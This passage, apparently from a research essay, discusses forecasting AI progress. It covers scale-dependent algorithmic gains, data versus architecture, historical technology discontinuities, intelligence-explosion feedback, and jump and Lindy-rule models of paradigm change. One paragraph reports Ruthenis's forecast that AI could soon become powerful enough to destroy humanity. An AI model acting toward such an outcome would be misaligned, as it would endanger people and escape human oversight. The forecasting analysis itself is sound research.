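| Together | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

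The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where shares add up to 100% because gains from different sources multiply. Together, the two changes give a gain of about 1,300-fold, and the other sources multiply that by 2.6 to reach 3,360-fold. Although 1,300 is 39% of 3,360, that percentage isn't a useful measure of their share, because the other sources' 2.6-fold gain doesn't correspond to the remaining 61%.

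The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in the fitted exponents could account for the difference.

### The same models, measured against two baselines

The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the model's efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the model is always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. The starting gain of 100 in this table is invented, and the other values follow from those rates.

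| Year | Training compute | Gain over LSTM | Gain over dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The LSTM column shows how poorly an abandoned design would perform at a budget nobody would give it. Forecasting whether a new architecture will overtake the transformer requires knowing its gain over the transformer, which the first of these trends doesn't measure.

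The zero is correct only if the 2-fold gain is the same at every scale, and it may not be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the last column should rise as well, and Gundlach and colleagues have understated how much of the progress depends on scale.

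A developer whose compute budget never grew would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of better hardware. Forethought calculated from an earlier version of their results that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute budgets. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to transformers.

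*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence with an extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While T exceeds A, better algorithms raise capability proportionally. If compute stops growing, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. In practice, algorithmic progress may have favored large scale partly because developers who were scaling up had reason to look for algorithms that worked well at scale. If so, researchers with fixed compute might have found other improvements, and past progress at fixed compute would understate what they could achieve.

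Gains can also look concentrated because the starting point was weak. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports on an AI agent that searched for better designs on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification test. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, and about four fifths of that came from the first change the agent accepted. That change added a feedforward sublayer, a standard part of transformers that the baseline lacked. If the baseline had already included one, the same search would have produced many small gains and no large one.

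### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the scaling runs had about 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 2023 compute budget is nearly five orders of magnitude larger than the largest of these runs. Epoch AI adds that scale dependence might itself vary with scale, so a gap that widens among tiny models could stop widening among large ones, and nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP to check.

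Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated it with the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. If the curves are held to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If their fitted coefficients are held fixed instead, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range is more informative, because the other calculation also moves the curves away from the measurements. That narrower range includes both 3,360 and 22,000, so the experiments don't show that the older estimate was wrong. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every variant, so their share is more reliable than the total.

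The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates the same way for every design, but the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers and has published very little on scaling LSTMs. The researchers acknowledge that unusually good settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, SGD was long thought to be much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made the difference very small. But the experiment may also have understated the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because the training sequences were only 128 tokens long and transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts.

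Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. In a 2021 study of speech, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, as they did in the language experiments. Other studies, including one of machine translation, found that architecture hardly affected the exponent. The language experiments give good reason to suspect that part of the measured trend comes from compute, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much.

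### How much of the progress is better data?

All the models in these experiments learned from the same collection of web text, so the experiments could not measure what better data contributed. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounted for most algorithmic progress. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. Millidge thought algorithms themselves were starting to matter more again in 2025, with reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and a new optimiser called Muon.

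Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer training data and newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and one public text collection. They trained models on combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

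If the two gains multiplied, changing both the recipe and the data would reduce the compute needed 44-fold. Patel and Han report a joint rate of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold over six years. They describe the effects as mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the reductions in compute fall well short of multiplying, much as they did for the separate components in the ablations.

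This conflicts less with the transformer's dominance than it seems to. Patel and Han's record starts in 2019 and includes only transformer recipes, so it misses the earlier switch from LSTMs. They also chose the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla rule. On the changes they both cover, the two studies indicate that years of adjustments to the transformer saved only a few-fold in compute at small scale. One reading consistent with both studies is that a single architectural change accounted for most of the gains up to about 2018, and that better data then contributed more than design changes.

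Small experiments could also mislead here, but in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text. A study cited by Forethought found that filtering helps when compute is limited but becomes harmful with enough compute. If so, tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP exaggerate the value of better data for the largest training runs and understate the value of designs that improve with scale. Many changes to the model also helped by making huge training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs that were already stable.

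The choice of test also matters. On the same benchmarks, the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 OpenWebText collection, perhaps because the questions favored ordinary web prose. A programming test could have ranked them differently. Patel and Han also did not look at synthetic data or text bought from experts.

Some apparent gains from data are transfers of compute. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only DistilBERT's training makes this look like a gain of more than 30-fold, but distillation also depends on the compute used to train the larger model.

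Epoch AI gives one reason to think data also matters at the largest scale. In the year before its essay, capabilities kept improving although training compute grew little, and gains that appear only as compute grows can't explain the improvement.

### What this changes for a forecaster

Extrapolating the 63% yearly gain over LSTMs means assuming that compute will keep growing 4.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same relation would give a 27% gain, and if compute stopped growing, it would give zero. A forecast of algorithmic progress therefore needs a forecast of training compute.

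Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed result avoids part of the problem, since larger budgets alone cannot lower it. Hernandez and Brown measured progress this way, so the 44-fold gain they found in vision must come from changes to the networks or their training. But if the target is easy, this measure can miss a design that does better at scale. Whether small tests can reveal such a design in advance is a separate problem.

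The overall rate of progress is also the wrong drift to use for either of two competing paradigms, because better data will usually help both, and most of that gain cancels when we estimate whether one will overtake the other. If data supplied two thirds of recent progress, the gap between two paradigms probably changed much more slowly than the headline rate of 3-fold or 6-fold a year. Patel and Han's results are consistent with this, but they compared only transformers with one another, and a very different paradigm might benefit more or less from the same text.

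Algorithms may matter less than money for forecasts of the best performance achieved regardless of budget. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared across all developers cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 7.5-fold over the period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, while the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

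Single comparisons in their data are also noisy. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as well as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. That gap equals three years of shared progress. Some of it reflects specialisation and fine-tuning, but a forecaster who represents each paradigm by one model a year could mistake such differences for a trend.

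Finally, when progress comes from a few large gains, the estimated drift and volatility depend on which years the record covers. For example, two hypothetical paradigms might both become about 1,000 times as efficient in ten years. The first improves 2-fold every year, while the second improves 1.3-fold in nine years and 97-fold in the other. A forecaster who had five yearly changes from the second paradigm, but not the large one, would estimate progress of 1.3-fold a year with no volatility. If the five included the large one, the estimate would be about 3.1-fold a year, although the paradigm never improved at that rate in any year. The forecaster can't tell from either record how often such large gains occur, and has to estimate that from the history of many technologies.

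## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trend, and is AI likely to?

AI has changed paradigms too few times for anyone to estimate from its history how often large advances occur. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, therefore looked at other technologies, from Egyptian pyramids to superconductors, and counted how often one had jumped ahead of its earlier trend.

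### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it skipped. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

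Its staff collected suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, then looked for historical data on measures that each jump might have affected. At each point in the data, they decided whether progress so far looked linear or exponential, extended that trend, and compared the result with the next data point. They called a jump robust if, in their subjective judgment, that next point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

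AI Impacts counts 38 trends, of which 20 had a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress and 12 had a large, robust one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a summary of the project, gives 37 trends in its introduction and 38 at the end. Grace also counts events, because one event can set records on several measures. Of the 63 events that caused jumps, five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years and ten caused robust jumps of more than 100 years. The jumps from the other 48 were not remarkable, because the earlier trends were too noisy, short or sparse.

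These are the ten events with large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
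| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

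Some of these sizes depend heavily on the choice of measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The sizes also depend on which curve the forecaster extends. Naval ships had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, and on that curve, rather than an exponential, the *Great Eastern* is only 11 to 13 years early.

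Jumps were most common in measures that did not track a technology's main purpose. In Grace's count, 16 measures of product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The six measures that came close to a product's overall performance had two jumps in total, neither large. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more like a performance measure, while the longest text a model can process is more like a feature. This suggests that a general capability index will be smoother than many of the figures companies advertise, although six trends is a small sample.

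### From selected cases to a base rate

AI Impacts found an average of about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year for each trend, or one every thousand years. These jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on the average trend. Neither figure applies to technology in general, because the project searched for suspected jumps.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 technologies and 50 of them have jumped. If people mostly suggest technologies that seem to have jumped, a sample of 38 could easily include 12 that did, giving a rate of 32% when the true rate is 5%. AI Impacts therefore calls its rate a loose upper bound. It adds that it covered some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

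Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this selection by using a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, and so estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point.

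That guess has some support. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a plausible big jump, and had found a large, robust jump in three of them. But some of his entries, such as robotics, are whole fields, and a field is more likely to contain a jump than any single technology within it. His judgements also rest mostly on encyclopedia articles, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

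Sempere also estimated that big jumps took 88 years to arrive on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This implies a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that jump at all, and about 0.1% for a technology picked at random. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance of ever having a big jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, though he said he had not derived these numbers in a principled way. Over five years, the chance of a big jump is 0.5% using the rate for a random technology and about 3% using his AI figures.

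### Jumps that smooth trends can predict

Two smooth trends can together produce a jump, as they did in transatlantic travel in 1919. Until then, ships made the fastest crossings, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aircraft were improving much more quickly but could not cross until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight averaged 106 knots, which AI Impacts estimates was 351 years ahead of the trend.

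The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 26 knots in 1903, close to the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. We can reproduce the later jump by assuming that aircraft gained five knots a year, which takes them from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919, and that ships gained 0.22, the rate implied by the 351-year figure. The size of the jump is then

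(aircraft speed − ship speed) / yearly gain of ships.

| Year aircraft can first cross | Aircraft speed | Ship speed | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 knots | 24.7 knots | 6 years |
| 1911 | 66 knots | 26.4 knots | about 180 years |
| 1919 | 106 knots | 28.2 knots | about 350 years |

The jump in this calculation is large because aircraft improved for 16 years without counting towards the record, not because their speed rose suddenly. A forecaster who charted only the fastest crossings would have missed the jump, but one who also charted the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted its rough date and its size.

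The 1957 missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only travel far if it starts fast. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, which in the late 1950s was hundreds of years ahead of the trend. The first missiles with that range were therefore certain to beat the record by a huge margin, and anyone watching rocket speeds rise could have predicted this.

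This kind of jump generally needs a challenger that is improving faster than the incumbent on the measure of interest but can't compete until it meets a minimum requirement on some other dimension. Four of the ten events in the table were Atlantic crossings of some kind, where the width of the ocean set the requirement. Telegraphs, for instance, already worked on land before they could cross the ocean.

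AI has similar requirements. Transformers for images outperformed older convolutional networks only when they were trained on far more than the roughly one million images in the standard ImageNet dataset. Response time ruled out hybrid designs for Mellum 2, regardless of their other merits. Reliability can also be a threshold. A system that does most of a job correctly saves little labour if a person still has to check everything, but it saves much more once those checks are unnecessary.

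For challengers like these, a forecaster can apply the overtaking formula to the challenger's own record, including the years when it was not competitive, and separately forecast when it will meet the requirement. This works only if the challenger has a record. Physicists could not have predicted the 1980s jump in superconducting temperatures from any earlier trend in ceramics, for example. They had understood the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 a ceramic superconducted at roughly that temperature, and within a year a related one did so above 90 kelvin.

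### Image recognition and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. In the ImageNet competition, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet, the network that learned its own visual features, mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this improvement was three years of progress if the trend is linear in the error rate, four if it is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal of the error rate. With only two earlier years of results, we can't tell which is right.

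Chess programs have a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses yearly ratings from 1984 to 2018 by a Swedish association that plays programs against one another. The best rating rose steadily, and its largest departure from the trend was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. That jump came partly from a new program, Deep Rybka 3, and partly from faster computers that the association began using for its tests at the same time.

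These results seem to favour continuity, but an advance must be much larger in AI than in a slower technology to be the same number of years ahead of trend. Before 1945, explosives had taken a thousand years to become about four times as powerful for their weight. At that rate, an explosive only 15% more powerful than the trend predicted would have been a century early. If the compute needed for a given AI result falls 3-fold a year, an advance must cut it by a factor of 59,000 to be even ten years early. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut compute 7.2-fold, which would have made it nearly two years early.

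A challenger two years behind its rival needs only a two-year jump to catch up. AI's leading paradigm could therefore be replaced several times without a single discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. The low base rate of century-long jumps gives little reason to expect the transformer to keep its lead.

In Grace's data, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise the estimated rate of progress as well as the level. The pattern may also apply to smaller jumps, and it would fit the possible steepening of AI progress in 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

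### Reasons to expect AI to stay near its trend

Google DeepMind researchers argued in 2025 that large jumps in general AI ability are unlikely because so many people are already trying to improve it. Companies spend billions of dollars a year and employ thousands of researchers, who look for the easiest large gains first and then divide the remaining work into many narrower problems. If progress requires solving all of these problems, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the gains from each problem add up instead, a good year on one partly offsets a bad year on another.

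Averaging can greatly reduce volatility. Suppose a field improves 3-fold a year, or 1.10 in natural logarithms. If all of that progress comes from one source, and the standard deviation of its yearly gains equals their average, the field's volatility is 1.10. If the progress comes in equal parts from 25 independent sources, each with a standard deviation equal to its own average gain, the volatility drops to 0.22. If those sources have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, it drops only to 0.53. Some correlation is likely, because a new chip or a better training library helps many projects at once.

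Atlantic crossings provide weak evidence that attention makes progress smoother. Speeds rose mostly in small steps while shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Aircraft designers later cared less about the crossing record, and it moved in larger steps. But the biggest jump followed a large cash prize from the *Daily Mail*, so attention did not prevent it.

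According to the DeepMind argument, ability will rise smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though these inputs may themselves grow suddenly. The argument doesn't cover a paradigm shift large enough to create a new set of problems with a different rate of progress. A forecast that one paradigm will overtake another is about this kind of shift. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how such a shift differs from incremental progress. The many small changes to the transformer after 2017 averaged out to a modest gain, while the switch from LSTMs supplied most of the estimated total.

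New approaches often start out worse than the ones they replace, which is another reason to expect continuity. Inventors improve a poor prototype until it is slightly better than the established product, and then buyers switch, so the best available performance barely changes even though the design is completely different. Early cars were only slightly better than horses for long journeys, and early refrigerators competed with ice shipped from Maine. Rockets are an exception. The transformer is a partial exception, because it beat Google's recurrent system on translation in the paper that introduced it, but its developers had presumably made worse versions first that outsiders didn't see.

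Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects AI labs to adopt a new paradigm only once language models stall. He expects progress to resume at about the same rate after a few months of confusion. The change of paradigm would then barely show on a chart of the best performance.

But Alexander also points out that a new paradigm could scale up much faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time building up the scale they now have. Developers with a design that works at 10²¹ FLOP would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ if they had to wait for training compute to grow 4.1-fold a year. A company that already has the chips could try the design at that scale within months, if it runs well on them.

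This unused potential weakens the argument that a challenger will rise slowly enough for everyone to see it coming. But the size of any jump in the record depends on the challenger's advantage at full scale. If the new design needs a tenth of the incumbent's compute for the same result, the record moves ahead by about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency normally improves 3-fold a year, or slightly more than one year if it improves 6-fold. Alexander's picture of an unbroken trend requires the first successful proposal to have only a small advantage, and he gives no reason why it should.

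### Reasons to expect a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, based his case for an intelligence explosion on compounding returns. He defines such an explosion as what happens when effort spent on improving thinking makes further improvement easier (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). AI systems that do AI research would design better successors, which would do the next round of research faster. Critics such as François Chollet reply that diminishing returns or other constraints will prevent an explosion.

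Which side is right depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the condition for progress to compound as

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

Under the paper's estimates, each extra point on the ECI must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so AI assistance alone would have to multiply research effort about sevenfold every year. A rough calculation from the past two years puts the actual effect below this threshold, but there is almost no direct evidence, because studies of AI assistance do not report results in a form that fits the formula.

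Evidence from narrower fields is mixed too. Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 how strongly software improvement feeds on itself when the stock of chips is fixed. In their model, a value above 1 means that growth accelerates without limit. They found 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, which has the best data. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI research needs large experiments too, so the estimates are too favourable to such runaway growth.

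Weaker feedback could still change the odds for rival paradigms. If large ideas arrive at a steady rate per unit of research, doubling research doubles the yearly chance of one. DeepMind's researchers would not count the result as a jump, because the inputs had grown too, but the incumbent paradigm would lose its lead just as early. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model and doubts anyone else knows it.

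Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, expects a jump for a different reason. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he argues that no known way of improving language models will produce general intelligence. He predicted that reinforcement learning would make them reliable on tasks with easily checked answers but would generalise little beyond them. Then, probably in the 2030s, someone would find a different approach, perhaps only a slight change to the existing architecture. Within about a year of that discovery, AI would become powerful enough to destroy humanity.

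Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but he said that if it did, his other predictions might be invalid. By late 2026, AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Proofs can be checked, so this does not refute his claim about tasks whose results cannot be. But he also wrote that language models were still as bad at long, complex tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5, and METR's measurements since then contradict that. His premise that the current paradigm is close to its limit looks much weaker than it did in March 2025.

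The second half of his forecast is also difficult, because making up for nearly eight years of little progress in one year would require about eight times the average rate of progress. A critic of the essay pointed out that the switch from LSTMs to transformers less than doubled the slope on one measure of language modelling. The critic thought it more likely that a new architecture would appear, take about two years to overtake the transformer, and then raise the rate of progress by half or double it.

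Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, gives the strongest reason to think that a much better paradigm exists. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design fits in a small genome, and humans learned farming, computing and rocketry without any change to that design. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and that researchers could find.

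Byrnes expects this algorithm to reach human level after training on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousand times less compute than developers used for language models in 2022. If the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.1-fold a year since then, that is nearly 300,000 times less than in 2026. At 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, the advance would equal more than 11 years of progress, enough to count as a discontinuity even by AI Impacts' definition. He thinks that going from the first impressive results to superhuman ability would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which would leave hardly any track record to extrapolate.

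One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he replies that simple, good ideas can still take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof in 2026 partly supports him, because it showed that there was an answer to find. But AI helped produce the proof, and Byrnes had doubted that language models would be more than a research tool, comparable to a search engine, in finding the next paradigm.

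The brain is evidence that a more efficient algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is about to discover it. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Foom and Doom 1* noted that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within ten years. Another replied that compute had only recently become cheap enough to test the relevant ideas, so past failure is a poor guide. Byrnes himself guessed that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away. His compute estimate also rests on a guess about which of the brain's operations matter, and no working system supports it.

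One researcher who replied to Byrnes gave about a 10% chance to a less extreme case, in which a sudden algorithmic advance is worth at least two years of overall AI progress and comes before AI can fully automate AI research. He gave about a 3% chance to a small team with few chips going from unimpressive results to superhuman AI within two weeks. These are one person's judgements, and he called them unstable. The 10% figure is still more useful than the frequency of century-long jumps for forecasting whether one paradigm will overtake another, because an advance of roughly two years could put a trailing paradigm ahead.

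### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether there is already a clear, continuous path to automating AI research or whether automating it requires overcoming large obstacles, which one participant called a "quantum leap". The researchers' answers varied by employer. Most of the seven at leading AI companies saw a clear path of incremental improvements. The nine academics were more divided, and several thought conceptual breakthroughs were necessary. Former employees of the leading companies had mixed views, while most participants from other companies and non-profit organisations saw major obstacles.

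People inside the companies had seen more recent models and had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. But believers are also more likely to join such companies, which have a commercial interest in optimism. Academics described the opposite pressure. They said that scepticism was part of their culture and that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they did not choose at random, and used an AI model to classify the answers. The interviews therefore show what the two sides believe and why, but not how common each view is among AI researchers.

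The participants agreed more about which part of research will be hard to automate. Fifteen of them distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas, partly because there is often no way to recognise such an idea before it succeeds. If ideas are harder to automate, automation will at first speed up improvements to the current paradigm more than the search for its replacement, making it harder for rival paradigms to catch up.

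## How can sudden algorithmic advances be put into a forecast?

Past frequencies show how rare large advances are, but not how likely a particular challenger is to outperform the current paradigm by a given date. Forecasters can estimate that likelihood in several ways, each of which requires a guess about when the next advance will come, how large it will be, or both.

### Jumps added to a random walk

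The most direct method keeps the random walk of the overtaking formula and adds a rare, large shock. If z(t) is the logarithm of the challenger's performance minus the logarithm of the incumbent's, then

z(t) = z(t−1) + difference in drifts + ordinary shock + jumps.

Jumps arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of at least one within τ years is

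1 − e^(−λτ).

Suppose a challenger needs ten times as much training compute as the incumbent for the same result, both improve at the same pace, and there are no ordinary shocks. The two trend lines are parallel, so extrapolation gives the challenger no chance. Now suppose the challenger's developers make an advance once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 per year), and each advance cuts the compute it needs by a factor of 30. One such advance turns the tenfold deficit into a threefold lead, and the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

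| Average wait for an advance | λ | Chance of overtaking within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 | 63% |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 39% |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 22% |
| 50 years | 0.02 | 10% |
| 100 years | 0.01 | 5% |

The size of the advances matters as much as their frequency. If each advance is only 7.2-fold, Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, the challenger needs two, and its chance at λ = 0.1 drops from 39% to 9%. If the incumbent also makes 30-fold advances at the same rate as the challenger, the challenger has a 27% chance of being ahead after five years, because it must have made more of them than the incumbent. An advance that the incumbent's developers can copy doesn't change the gap.

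With ordinary shocks included, the forecaster applies the overtaking formula once for each possible number of jumps and weights the results by how likely that number is:

Pr = Σₖ [e^(−λτ)(λτ)ᵏ / k!] · Φ((μ_Z + kJ)/σ_Z).

Here k is the number of jumps, J is the logarithm of their size, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With volatilities of 0.5 and 1.0 and five yearly changes, as in the invented contest between two AI paradigms, ordinary shocks alone give this challenger a 26% chance of being ahead after five years. Adding the 30-fold jumps raises that to 43%. If the record used to estimate volatility already contains a jump, the estimate partly reflects that jump, so the forecaster has to remove the jump from the record first to avoid counting it twice.

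The method's main weakness is that λ is estimated from very few events. If a field has had one large advance in ten years, the best estimate of λ is 0.1 per year, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0025 to 0.56. Over that interval, the chance of at least one large advance in the next five years ranges from 1% to 94%. Three advances in thirty years give the same best estimate and narrow the five-year chance to between 10% and 77%, which is still too wide for most decisions.

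### The Lindy rule

Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait for the next paradigm without estimating λ. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted T years will probably last about as long again:

P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t).

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment between two advances. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, more than t years remain only when that share is below T/(T + t).

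By the essay's count, nine years have passed since the transformer. The chance of something equally revolutionary is therefore 25% within three years, 36% (5/14) within five, and 50% within nine. There is also a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years.

The rule is the jump model with an unknown λ. Someone who starts with no idea of even the scale of λ, and then sees one advance followed by nine quiet years, gets exactly this formula from Bayes' theorem. The rule's long tail comes from not knowing the rate. If we knew that advances come once every nine years on average, the five-year chance would be slightly higher, at 43%, but the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be only 5%.

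The rule assumes that today is a random moment in the interval between two advances. The essay dates modern deep learning to 2010, 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Someone who applied the rule every year in between would have put the median date too early for the first 21 years and too late for the last 21. Any interval splits evenly in this way, whatever causes the advances, so the rule is well calibrated for a forecaster who knows nothing else. A forecaster who knows that a promising challenger is already being tested, or that hundreds of such challengers have failed, should depart from it.

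The choice of events has a larger effect. The essay lists several landmarks, and each gives its own answer.

| Last advance of the relevant kind | Years since | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 4 years | 56% |
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 71% |

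It makes sense that smaller advances come sooner. But the last two kept the transformer, so another like them would not settle a bet on whether the transformer will be replaced. Counting all four advances as the same kind of event would give a 66% chance of at least one more in the next five years. This uses an extension of the rule: if n advances occurred over T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (T/(T + t))ⁿ. Sempere's figures for a big discontinuity in AI gave about 3% over the same five years. Most of the difference comes from which events are counted.

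The rule also measures time in calendar years. The essay accepts that the easy discoveries may already be gone, but argues that fields attract more researchers as they age, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI itself will add to the effort, the essay treats Lindy's waiting times as an upper bound. If we count research effort instead of years, and effort grows by 22% a year while discoveries don't get harder, the nine years since 2017 contain only about 4.2 years' worth of work at today's rate. The median wait then drops from nine years to three, and the five-year chance rises to 67%. If discoveries get harder as fast as effort grows, the original estimates still apply. The essay gives no measurement that would decide between these cases.

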